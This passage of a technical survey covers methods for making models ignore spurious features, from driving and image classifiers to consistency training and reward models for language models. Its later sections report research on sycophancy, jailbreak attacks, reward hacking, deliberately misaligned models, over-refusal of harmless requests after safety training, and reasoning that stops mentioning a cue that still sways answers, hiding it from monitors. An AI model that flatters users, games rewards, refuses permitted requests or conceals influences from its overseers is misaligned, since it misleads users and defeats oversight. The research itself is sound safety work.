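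Thorough augmentation is the sensible first choice, because it has no penalty weight to tune and the penalties didn't improve on it when the augmented copies covered the full range of changes. A penalty is worth adding when the copies cover only part of that range, or when the original data must stay in the training set. If making good copies of every example is impractical, a few carefully made pairs are better than many poor ones. If no one can make realistic pairs, the remaining options are masks and concept directions, and their results need checking on data in which the feature actually changes.

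## Handling features that are reliable only in some contexts

An augmentation or a mask usually treats a feature the same way in every input. This fails when the feature is misleading in some situations and useful in others. Ghosal and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that uses the speed of the car in the next lane. On an open road, that car may be braking to turn left, and the self-driving car risks a rear-end collision if it brakes too. But at a pedestrian crossing, that car's braking may be the only sign of a pedestrian it blocks from view.

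A model that always ignores the next lane would miss the pedestrian, but a model with no invariance would tend to copy the car there everywhere, because cars in adjacent lanes usually slow down together. Context can also help or mislead in photographs. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2024) shows a dog that is nearly impossible to identify without the owners around it, and a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, where the background suggests a snow leopard.

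Ghosal and colleagues call this setting *contextual reliability*. A *context* is a type of situation, and a feature is spurious in a context if the best predictor for that context would not respond to it. The quantity to minimize is the expected loss in the worst combination of group $k$ and context $c$:

$$\max_{k,\,c}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{k,c}}\big[\ell(f(x;\theta),\,y)\big]$$

A single network could in principle learn when to use the neighbour's speed and when to ignore it, since the crossing is visible in its input. But to do this it must tell the contexts apart, and its only evidence that they differ is that the speed predicts the right action better in some scenes than in others. That evidence is weak if misleading neighbours are rare in the training data.

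### Predicting which features to use

The solution that Ghosal and colleagues propose is to supply the missing evidence directly. Their method, *explicit non-spurious feature prediction* (ENP), trains one model to choose the features and another to make the prediction:

1. An expert looks at a small share of the training examples and marks the features that the best predictor would use in each.
2. A *feature predictor* learns from these annotations to mark the features in any input. It then marks the rest of the training set.
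3. The target model trains on copies in which the features marked as spurious have random or zero values, while the label stays the same.
4. At test time, the feature predictor marks the new input, the system perturbs the spurious features in the same way, and the target model makes its prediction from the result.

The expert doesn't have to list the contexts. Someone who sees a crossing knows the next lane matters there, but may not think of "crossings" as a category when asked to divide a dataset into types of situation.

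Setting a feature to zero at test time prevents the target model from using it, even if training did not remove all of the model's dependence on it. The system can still respond to the feature, because the feature predictor receives the complete input. For example, the output may change if a change in the neighbour's speed makes the feature predictor mark that speed as useful.

### Two contexts in numbers

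Ghosal and colleagues analyse a classification problem with Gaussian features. In its simplest form, the label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$, and $x_1$ has mean $y$ and variance 1 everywhere. The other feature, $x_2$, is more informative than $x_1$ in context A, but noisy and reversed in context B:

$$x_2 \sim N(y,\ \gamma)\ \text{ in A}, \qquad x_2 \sim N(-y,\ 1/\gamma)\ \text{ in B}$$

A third feature indicates the context and has no relation to the label. Take $\gamma = 0.25$, so that $x_2$ has variance 0.25 in A and 4 in B. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its accuracy is $\Phi(m/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, $m$ is the mean of the weighted sum when $y = 1$, and $s$ is its standard deviation.

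Using only $x_1$ gives an accuracy of $\Phi(1) = 84.1\%$ in both contexts. The best weights for A are 1 and 4. In A, they give a mean of 5 and a variance of $1 + 16 \times 0.25 = 5$, so the accuracy is $\Phi(\sqrt5) = 98.7\%$. In B, the same weights give a mean of $-3$ and a variance of 65, so the accuracy falls to 35.5%, which is worse than guessing. ERM approaches this solution when nearly all the training data come from A.

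Masking means setting $x_2$ to zero in B and leaving it alone in A. The table also shows what happens if the feature predictor recognizes the context only 90% of the time:

| Classifier | Context A | Context B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Best weights for A, used everywhere | 98.7% | 35.5% | 67.1% |
| The same, with $x_2$ masked in B | 98.7% | 84.1% | 91.4% |
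| The same, with the context recognized 90% of the time | 97.3% | 79.3% | 88.3% |
| Separate best weights for each context | 98.7% | 86.8% | 92.8% |

The bottom row shows that the annotation is an approximation. The best classifier for B gives $x_2$ a weight of $-0.25$, because a reversed feature still carries information. By the definition above, $x_2$ is therefore not spurious in B, although it is annotated as spurious. Ghosal and colleagues assume that $\gamma$ is very small, which makes $x_2$ so noisy in B that ignoring it barely lowers performance. At $\gamma = 0.25$, ignoring it lowers performance by 2.7 points.

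Masking also doesn't improve accuracy in the worst context. At best it matches the 84.1% of the classifier that uses only $x_1$, and every mistake the feature predictor makes in B lowers masking's accuracy. A developer who cares only about the worst case would therefore have no reason to use it here. Any gain comes from A and shows up in the average over both contexts, which Ghosal and colleagues plot for their simulations. With the numbers above, masking beats $x_1$ alone on this average only if the feature predictor is right more than 77% of the time.

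Accuracy also depends on how the system masks a feature. Ghosal and colleagues' formula for ENP in context B removes the signal in $x_2$ but keeps its noise, and with these values accuracy is only 54.9%. Setting $x_2$ to zero removes both and gives the 84.1% in the table.

Other ways of using context labels have different weaknesses. Group DRO with the contexts as groups ends up using only $x_1$, since any weight on $x_2$ helps one context and hurts the other. Training a separate classifier for each context is best with unlimited data, but the classifier for a rare context learns from few examples. If B supplies 5% of the data, Ghosal and colleagues' upper bound on generalization error in B is about 4.5 times as large for separate classifiers as for ENP, which learns the weight on $x_1$ from both contexts. These are only upper bounds, so the actual errors may not differ by that much. But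 in simulations with 100 training examples, separate classifiers did badly, while ENP stayed close to its accuracy with unlimited data. ENP also kept its advantage with a small neural network, which could have learned to switch by itself.

### Unreadable birds

The first experiment uses *Corrupted Waterbirds*, a version of Waterbirds in which Ghosal and colleagues blurred and cropped 5% of the birds so heavily that the background became the only usable evidence. A model should rely on the background only when the bird is unrecognizable.

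| Method | Extra labels on the training images | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 67% |
| Group DRO | Background, all images | 60% |
| Group DRO with contexts | Background and context, all images | 73% |
| ENP | Features to use, 10% of images | 72.8% |
| Augmentation with the true contexts | Context, all images | 73% |

Group DRO did worse than ERM here, although it does far better on the ordinary Waterbirds dataset. ENP matched the methods that were given the context of every image. Blurred birds are easy to detect, and the feature predictor was right 99.9% of the time with 10% of the images annotated and 97.5% with 2%. With 0.5% annotated, it was right 90% of the time, which is below the 95% that always answering "clear" would achieve on images with the same share of blurred birds.

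The worst-group figures leave out two of the eight groups: unreadable waterbirds on land and unreadable landbirds on water. Ghosal and colleagues excluded them because no model could identify these birds. But backgrounds in the test set are uncorrelated with bird type, so across all the unreadable birds, the background predicts the type no better than chance. It is useful only because the score omits the birds for which it is misleading. With all eight groups included, a model that relied on the background would score close to zero on the worst one, which is worse than guessing. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can use the background when the bird is unreadable, assuming that the background is always reliable in those cases.

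ENP also had an advantage over ERM and both versions of Group DRO because it was given the bird's true outline in both training and test images. Its feature predictor only had to detect whether the bird was blurred, and the system used the outline to identify the background pixels. For each clear image, the system added noise to those pixels in several copies and averaged the model's scores over the copies. A deployed version would have to get the outline from a segmentation model, which would make errors.

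### A car with a faulty speedometer

In MountainCar, a standard control problem, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Ghosal and colleagues trained policies to imitate an expert from 100 demonstrations, with the car's position, velocity and previous action as inputs. Experts often repeat an action, so a policy can fit the demonstrations well by copying the previous action, but perform badly when it drives the car itself.

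In *Noisy MountainCar*, the right action depends on which way the car is moving. The velocity reading is very noisy on part of the track, and there the previous action helps indicate the car's direction. On the rest of the track, the policy should ignore the previous action.

The score falls with every step until the car reaches the top, and a car that never gets there scores $-200$. Higher scores are better:

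| Method | Average score over 10 runs |
|---|---|
| Imitation with the previous action | −194.0 |
| Imitation without it | −170.4 |
| Learning from trial runs which inputs cause the expert's actions | −188.3 |
| Collecting data where the policy is uncertain | −195.2 |
| Group DRO with contexts | −188.3 |
| ENP, 10% annotated | −139.5 |

This is the most convincing of the three experiments. The score covers the whole task, and ENP chose its features at test time without outside help. It beat the best alternative by 31 points, which is large compared with the spread between runs (about 14 points for ENP and 10 for imitation without the previous action). However, the context was easy to recognize, because the velocity was noisy only in a fixed part of the state space. The feature predictor learned this perfectly from the annotated tenth of the data.

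### Which road users matter

The third experiment used real traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with annotations from *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022). The dataset records the movements of an autonomous vehicle and the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around it, which researchers call *agents*. Five people watched each 20-second scene and marked every agent that influenced the vehicle's driving. An agent counted as *causal* if at least one person marked it, because Roelofs and colleagues wanted to avoid deleting an agent that mattered.

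On average, 13% of the agents in a scene were labelled causal. Of these, 24% were picked by only one of the five people. Roelofs and colleagues call the judgement inherently subjective, since human drivers also differ in what they respond to.

They then deleted all the non-causal agents and measured how much the predictions of several models changed. The models output six possible paths for the vehicle, and the error is the average distance in metres between the true path and the closest of the six. A scene's error typically changed by 25% to 38% of the original average error. Much of the change cancelled out across scenes. For one model, MultiPath++, error fell in 43% of scenes, and the average rose only from 0.376 to 0.395.

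Ghosal and colleagues treated each agent as a feature and trained MultiPath++ on part of the dataset. Their feature predictor learned from a fifth of the annotated scenes and classified 84.9% of agents correctly. They tested every model on scenes without the non-causal agents:

| Training | Error (metres) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.817 |
| Random agents deleted | 0.815 |
| Non-causal agents deleted, annotated scenes only | 0.801 |
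| ENP: predicted non-causal agents deleted in all scenes | 0.774 |

ENP reduced the error by 5%, while deleting agents at random had almost no effect, so it mattered which agents were deleted. But the experiment tests only the training half of ENP. Human labels had already removed the irrelevant agents from the test scenes, so the test did not use the feature predictor. In a real car, the predictor would have to choose which agents to remove, and it would get about one in seven wrong. Ignoring a relevant pedestrian is far more dangerous than attending to a parked car, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often each error occurs.

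These experiments seem to need little annotation. Raising the annotated share of the driving scenes from 5% to 50% improved the feature predictor's accuracy only from 83% to 85%. More labels of the same kind would therefore not bring it close to the accuracy on birds, which was nearly perfect. Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels. For example, an agent may have been labeled for something that happened in the 20-second scene but outside the 9.1-second prediction example.

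### Problems with the driving annotations

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, point out two further problems with these labels. One is that they omit indirect effects. If the first car in a queue brakes, the autonomous vehicle at the back will soon have to brake too, but Roelofs and colleagues expected their annotators to mark only the car directly ahead of it.

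The other is that the annotators judged agents one at a time, while the test deletes them together. Suppose two pedestrians block the same lane. Removing either would change nothing, but removing both would let the car drive on. Rahimi and colleagues simulated crowds of pedestrians and reran scenes with chosen agents removed. The person whose path they tracked often behaved differently when they removed more than two supposedly irrelevant neighbours. So in ENP, a copy of a scene with many agents missing may have the wrong label, even if every annotation was right by itself.

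In the same simulations, existing models made errors about ten times as large when estimating the effect of a relevant neighbour as when estimating the effect of an irrelevant one. They mostly underestimated the effects of relevant neighbours, especially those with indirect effects. The comparison partly reflects how error is measured, since a model that ignored every neighbour would make no error on the irrelevant ones. It still suggests that teaching a model what to ignore solves only part of the problem.

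Rahimi and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no labels with the size of each neighbour's effect, which the simulator can calculate. They trained a model so that its internal representation changed more when they removed a neighbour with a larger effect, while also training it to predict real movements. On recordings of basketball players, this lowered the error from 0.562 to 0.544 metres. Augmenting the data by deleting irrelevant neighbours instead raised the error slightly, from 0.562 to 0.569. The gain is small, but the method required no human annotation.

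### Choosing features without annotations

Other researchers have tried to learn which features matter from the prediction task alone. *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (Sristi et al., 2023) describes a network that turns input features on or off depending on context variables that the developer supplies. Training keeps whichever features help on the training data, so on Waterbirds, where the background matches 95% of the birds, it would do little to turn the background off.

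Like ENP, the driving model CRiTIC, which Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Curb Your Attention*, has two parts. One estimates which agents influence which, and the other predicts each agent's path while largely ignoring the agents that don't seem to influence it. The first part is trained without annotations of influence. Instead, a penalty pushes it to keep only a few links between agents, so it has to keep the ones that most improve the predictions.

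| Model | Error on original scenes (metres) | Change when non-causal agents disappear |
|---|---|---|
| MTR, the best earlier model on this test | 0.339 | 21.5% |
| CRiTIC, keeping 20% of links | 0.362 | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC, keeping 4% of links | 0.389 | 9.9% |

Ahmadi and colleagues describe this as an improvement of up to 54% in robustness without a significant loss of accuracy. On their main benchmark, CRiTIC was about as accurate as MTR, but in the robustness test, the version with the 54% improvement had a 15% larger error than MTR. They note that a model that ignored all other agents would be perfectly robust to deletions, so a robustness score of this kind is informative only alongside accuracy and a check that the model still responds to agents that matter.

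Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) made that check in *Super Agents and Confounders*. They first measured how much each surrounding agent helped or hurt the predictions of several recent models. For one model, QEANet, the error was 1.116 metres with no other agents, 1.053 with all of them and 0.961 with only the helpful ones. Knowing which agents to ignore could therefore improve predictions more than including all the agents does now. The 0.961 is optimistic, because identifying the helpful agents required knowing the true path.

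Among QEANet networks that differed only in their random starting point, agreement about which agents were helpful was only slightly above chance. In another model, MTR, agents that humans had labelled causal were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the prediction. Either the models use the wrong agents, or the human labels are a poor guide to which agents help a model, or both.

Jost and colleagues then added a component that limits how much information about other agents reaches the model, again without annotations. For a model called EDA, this reduced the change caused by deleting non-causal agents from 17.0% to 14.8%, and the change caused by deleting causal agents from 72.7% to 65.6%. The model had become less sensitive to both kinds of agent, and Jost and colleagues conclude that the component did not help it distinguish the agents that matter. This supports using annotations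 or some other outside information about relevance.

Unlabelled data from a new context can indicate how a model should use features that are reliable only in some contexts. *In-Context Symmetries* (2024) describes an image model that becomes sensitive to rotation or ignores it, depending on the examples that accompany the input. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proposes relearning how to use the unstable features in each new environment. A predictor that uses only stable features labels the new data, and these imperfect labels show how the unstable features relate to the label there.

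In context B of the Gaussian example, a classifier using $x_1$ would label 84.1% of new examples correctly. Among those it labelled $1$, the average of $x_2$ would be about $-0.68$. The negative average shows that $x_2$ is reversed, so a model could give it a negative weight and approach 86.8% accuracy, which is not achievable when $x_2$ is masked. But this method needs a batch of data from a single context. A car approaching a crossing has only one scene, so its model must already be able to identify the context.

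## Training language models and reward models to ignore known cues

A user's stated opinion can mislead a language model much as a background can mislead a bird classifier. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a multiple-choice question about how inflation affects saving. The correct answer is D, that inflation discourages saving. In another version of the prompt, the user says the answer is C, that inflation forces households to save more. The user gives no argument, so a model that switches from D to C has no good reason to do so.

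This tendency to adopt the user's views is called *sycophancy*. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat it as a failure of the invariance $f(g(x)) = f(x)$, where $g$ changes the opinion the user reveals but not the question. They point out that each response may look coherent by itself, so the problem only becomes clear when someone compares the responses to both versions.

*Consistency training* uses such pairs as training data. The developer adds irrelevant text to a *clean* prompt to make a *cued* prompt, then trains the model to respond to the cued prompt as it would to the clean one. Adding a sentence to a prompt is much easier than changing the background of a photograph. The developer doesn't need to know the correct answers, because the target is the model's own response to the clean prompt. If that response is wrong, the model learns to give the same wrong answer to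 the cued prompt.

### Three ways to enforce consistency

*Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, works on the model's output. The original model first writes a response $y$ to the clean prompt $x$. The developer then fine-tunes the model to produce the same response to the cued prompt $\tilde x$:

$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, \tilde x)$$

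Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token (a word or part of a word), given the prompt and the tokens so far.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, proposed working on the model's internal state instead. Their method, *activation consistency training* (ACT), uses the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer of the network reads and updates. Write $h_{t,l}$ for this vector at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ for the original model's parameters, which stay fixed. The loss is

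$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde x) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

The average covers all layers, but only the final tokens that both prompts share. These tokens include the whole question if the user's opinion comes before it, but only the few tokens after the opinion if the opinion follows the answer options.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on cued prompts and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompts. The model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the intervention. Overwriting a single middle layer gave 65%. Training with ACT later brought the same model to 64%, about two-fifths of the gain from overwriting everything. Part of the gap between ACT and full overwriting may come from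 restricting the loss to the prompts' shared ending, which they did because training on all the tokens was unstable.

*On-policy consistency training* (OPCT), the method of Han and colleagues, starts with two copies of the model. The *student* receives the cued prompt and writes a response. The *teacher*, which never changes, receives the clean prompt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's response. The training signal for each token is

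$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, \tilde x) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. Suppose the response is a single letter. The student, which has read the user's claim, gives C a probability of 0.6 and D a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. If the student writes C, $\delta = \ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79$, and training makes C less likely. If it writes D, $\delta = \ln(0.4/0.9) = -0.81$, and training makes D more likely. The average over the student's answers is $0.6 \times 1.79 - 0.4 \times 0.81 = 0.75$. This is the KL divergence between student and teacher.

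With one-letter answers and enough samples, BCT would lead to the same probabilities. The methods differ more when the model reasons at length before answering. BCT trains the model only on text it wrote without the cue, so the model gets no practice at correcting itself if it still starts to argue for the user's answer. OPCT trains on whatever the student writes, including such arguments. On the inflation question, a model trained with BCT reasoned its way to the user's answer, C, while the same model trained with OPCT answered D.

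### Effects on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues tested BCT and ACT on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after adding a wrong suggestion from the user to each question. The table shows how often each model chose a different option from the user's:

| Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
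| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The four Gemma models improved by about 10 to 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the least sycophantic to begin with and improved much less. Accuracy on questions without suggestions stayed within 2.5 points of the original for every model.

BCT, which trains a model on its own responses, preserved accuracy better than training on an older model's responses. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini to ignore cues using responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo, its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. With BCT, it fell to 89.1%.

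Han and colleagues compared OPCT with BCT on three models that reason before they answer. On average, the models gave the user's wrong answer to 15.4% of the cued questions before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after OPCT. Some of these answers are ordinary mistakes, because a model may choose the same wrong option without any suggestion. After OPCT, the models chose that option only 1 to 3 percentage points more often on cued prompts than on clean ones.

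BCT and OPCT differed more in how much they reduced the models' other abilities. BCT lowered the scores of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, by 15 to 35 points on tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and instruction following. OPCT kept scores within about 7 points of the original model's, a much smaller loss but not always a negligible one. Irpan and colleagues saw no comparable damage from BCT in their sycophancy experiments, but they measured only MMLU and switched off Gemini's reasoning. Training on long passages of fixed reasoning may cause the damage, although neither paper isolates this effect. OPCT also requires more computation, because the student must generate new responses at every step and the teacher must score them.

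Developers can also match other parts of the network. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, matched attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, and the activations of the network's feed-forward layers. Both versions reduced sycophancy more than BCT did. But in another test, where users repeatedly rejected the model's responses until its replies sounded distressed, only BCT helped, while ACT and both new methods made the problem worse.

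### Refusing harmless requests

Consistency training can also teach a model to keep refusing a harmful request when someone adds text designed to get around the refusal. Here the method has a clearer cost. Irpan and colleagues measured how often such attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, and how often the model answered harmless requests that look harmful:

| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
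|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| BCT and ACT together | 6.6% | 75.7% |

BCT stopped most of the attacks but left about a quarter of the harmless requests unanswered. The training data help explain why. Every target response was a refusal, because the data included only requests that the model refused when asked directly but answered when they were altered. A model can fit such data by refusing more often in general, just as a bird classifier can become invariant by giving every picture the same label.

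The loss on everyday requests is probably smaller, because the 191 harmless test prompts were chosen to look dangerous. Irpan and colleagues also expect that adding harmless requests with proper answers to the training data would help, but they left these out to compare the methods in isolation.

### When the clean response is already bad

Consistency training copies what the model does without the cue, so it can spread bad behaviour as well as good. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this with models that they had deliberately made to misbehave. They fine-tuned open models to show one of four problems, applied consistency training, and measured how the rate of the problem changed. The table gives the average change in percentage points for ACT and BCT, with the share of the 20 runs in which the problem became less common:

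| Problem | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −55.2 (100%) | −48.5 (95%) |
| Emergent misalignment (broadly harmful behaviour after narrow harmful training) | −17.2 (95%) | −17.5 (95%) |
| Planted spurious correlation | +9.5 (30%) | −13.2 (70%) |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 (10%) | +10.0 (35%) |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment fell sharply, but sycophancy rose. The rise was statistically significant with ACT but not with BCT. Five other consistency methods also increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it.

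Of these problems, the planted correlation is the most like Waterbirds. The models learned from restaurant reviews in which mentions of the ambiance correlated with a particular range of ratings, and the test reversed that correlation. Neither ACT nor BCT had a significant effect, and across all seven methods the problem became less common in half the runs. Consistency training therefore did not reliably protect against a spurious correlation the model had already learned.

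Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their sycophancy result and that of Irpan and colleagues to the models' responses to clean prompts, which served as training targets. Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, whose clean responses were usually not sycophantic. Africa and Mani had first trained their models to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems, so the targets often contained the behaviour that the training was supposed to remove. The effect also depended on the starting model, which fits this explanation. Among Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the base versions, but changed it by only −0.2 points in versions that developers had already trained to follow instructions.

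The explanation is incomplete. Africa and Mani's example of a clean prompt asks the model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It contains no opinion for the model to agree with, so it is unclear how a response could be sycophantic. Bad responses to clean prompts also can't explain why reward hacking fell. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking is brittle because it takes many forms, while sycophantic responses follow a fixed template that survives changes to the prompt.

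A developer can act on the main point without determining the mechanism. Irpan and colleagues kept only the harmful requests that the model had refused in their clean form, and a developer can check clean responses in a similar way for any cue.

### Influence that the model no longer mentions

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that a cue affected its answer, and developers use this reasoning to monitor models. BCT can train a model to stop mentioning a cue that still affects its answers. The target response comes from a prompt without the cue, so it never mentions the cue, and training penalizes any response that does.

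*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) looked at questions where a cue had changed the model's answer to the one the cue suggested. After BCT, both tested models mentioned the cue much less often in these cases. Training on two copies of the clean prompt did not have this effect, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the drop.

Their alternative, *rate-matching consistency training* (RMCT), compares only how often the model gives the suggested answer. Let $p$ be that rate with the cue and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the rate without it. A response to the cued prompt receives the reward

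$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p)$$

where $T$ is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. If the rates are 40% with the cue and 5% without it, following the cue earns $-0.35 \times 0.6 = -0.21$ and not following it earns $0.35 \times 0.4 = 0.14$. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so the model is free to mention the cue.

RMCT reduced the influence of the trained cue less than BCT did. On five kinds of cue that were not in the training data, the two methods did equally well with Llama 3.1 8B, but only RMCT improved results on average with gpt-oss-20b. Models trained with RMCT mostly continued to mention the cue, although gpt-oss-20b mentioned the trained cue less often. RMCT needed 64 training questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but it sampled 128 responses to each version of each question.

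### Correct suggestions lose influence too

Users are sometimes right, and the best predictor would then take their suggestions into account. Suppose a user picks the correct one of four options half of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. A suggestion of C then makes C three times as likely relative to each other option, since $0.5$ is three times $0.5/3$. A model that gave D a probability of 0.4 and C a probability of 0.3 should switch to C, but one that gave them 0.9 and 0.05 should stay with D. The suggestion is like the background behind an unreadable bird: it helps when the other evidence is weak. It would be spurious only if users were right no more often than chance. (This assumes that the user's mistakes are independent of the model's.)

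Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether trained models keep this distinction. They applied BCT, ACT, attention matching and RMCT to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the same questions for each method. They then took questions that the models answered wrongly without a cue, and suggested either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. Training reduced both by almost the same amount. Across the four methods, the fall for correct suggestions minus the fall for wrong ones ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points.

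Ignoring the cue minimizes every one of the training objectives. Including correct suggestions in the training data did not help. Of the 1,213 training questions, 239 came with a correct suggestion, but BCT's target was still the model's own clean answer. For Gemma, that answer disagreed with the correct suggestion in 144 of the 239 cases, so these examples trained the model to reject correct suggestions. Gupta and colleagues also tried targets that depended on whether the suggestion was correct, but these mostly weakened BCT's effect on wrong suggestions.

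The effect of the training also depended on where the cue appeared. Gupta and colleagues had placed every training cue before the question. When they moved the cue to the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence, and BCT made Llama follow wrong suggestions more often than before. Only RMCT on Llama was much less affected by the move.

One possible reason training works better on suggestions at the start of a prompt than at the end is that these models read from left to right. A suggestion at the start can change how the model processes the question, and training can correct this as the model reads the question, but a suggestion at the end comes too late for that correction. Tests of a small set of attention heads that carry the cue to the answer suggest that training leaves part of the mechanism intact. Resetting those heads to their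 values on the same prompt without the cue corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%.

A model that favours one answer can appear to resist cues. Gemma trained with RMCT answered D to 54% of questions that contained no suggested answer, and a model that favours D will follow suggestions of A, B or C less often. Gupta and colleagues found that this preference accounted for much of RMCT's apparent advantage on Gemma.

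### How reward models reinforce spurious features

Many developers train a language model with a *reward model*, which scores its responses. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual loss is

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

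The language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This makes spurious features more dangerous than in a classifier, because the language model can learn to produce them. If people often preferred longer responses, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the language model can raise its score by padding.

Reward models can also favour whatever answer the user suggests. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measures how often a wrong suggestion misleads a reward model that would otherwise be correct. Across five reward models and four datasets, the rate ranged from 11.7% to 86.9%. Removing an internal direction associated with agreement had inconsistent effects. For example, it lowered the rate from 36.5% to 16.0% for one model and dataset, and raised it from 75.6% to 88.7% for another.

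### Matching scores across lengths

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, train reward models with a penalty based on counterfactual invariance, the requirement that the score would be the same had the spurious feature been different. For length, they sort the responses into $M$ bins, from short to long, and penalize differences between the distributions of scores:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

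$P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. MMD, the *maximum mean discrepancy*, measures the distance between two distributions and is zero when they are the same.

Like the overall penalty of Veitch and colleagues, this one can penalize a perfect model if, for example, long responses really are good more often than short ones. A *conditional* version avoids this by comparing lengths separately within the preferred responses and within the rejected ones.

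Wang and colleagues tested both versions on a planted phrase. They added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones, trained reward models on these pairs, and used them to train a language model. They report the share of test prompts for which all 50 sampled responses contained the phrase:

| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase in all 50 responses |
|---|---|
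| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The conditional penalty helped most, but the measure makes the improvement look larger than it is. If every response independently had a 96.8% chance of containing the phrase, all 50 would contain it for only about 20% of prompts. The experiment also provides little evidence about agreement with false claims, because the user's suggested answer was always correct.

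Results on classifying reviews were mixed. Wang and colleagues selected training reviews so that every positive one mentioned a particular concept, such as food. On Yelp restaurant reviews, with price as the concept, the conditional penalty raised accuracy on reviews that mention price from 71.5% to 99.0%. On IMDB film reviews, it lowered average accuracy on reviews that mention the concept from 73.9% to 57.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The unconditional penalty raised that average from 73.9% to 88.0%. A developer would therefore need to try both versions and check accuracy as well as bias.

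### Causal and neutral pairs

Wang and colleagues' penalty requires a list of spurious features. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, instead ask a language model to list what makes a response good, such as accuracy and relevance. Their method, Crome, then adds two kinds of training pair:

- A *causal pair* contains a response and a copy that a language model has rewritten to improve or worsen one of the listed qualities. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
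- A *neutral pair* contains two responses placed after an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the reward model learns to score them equally, even if one is longer or better formatted.

For a neutral pair whose scores differ by $\Delta$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

It is smallest at $\Delta = 0$, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 1.13 at $\Delta = 2$.

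Crome's causal pairs resemble the counterfactual edits that reverse a text's label, and both depend on the editor covering the qualities that matter. Missing a quality is probably less serious in Crome, because its training data also includes the original human preferences, which can still teach the reward model about that quality.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier augmentation method, on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B when the reward model reads both responses together:

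| Category | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

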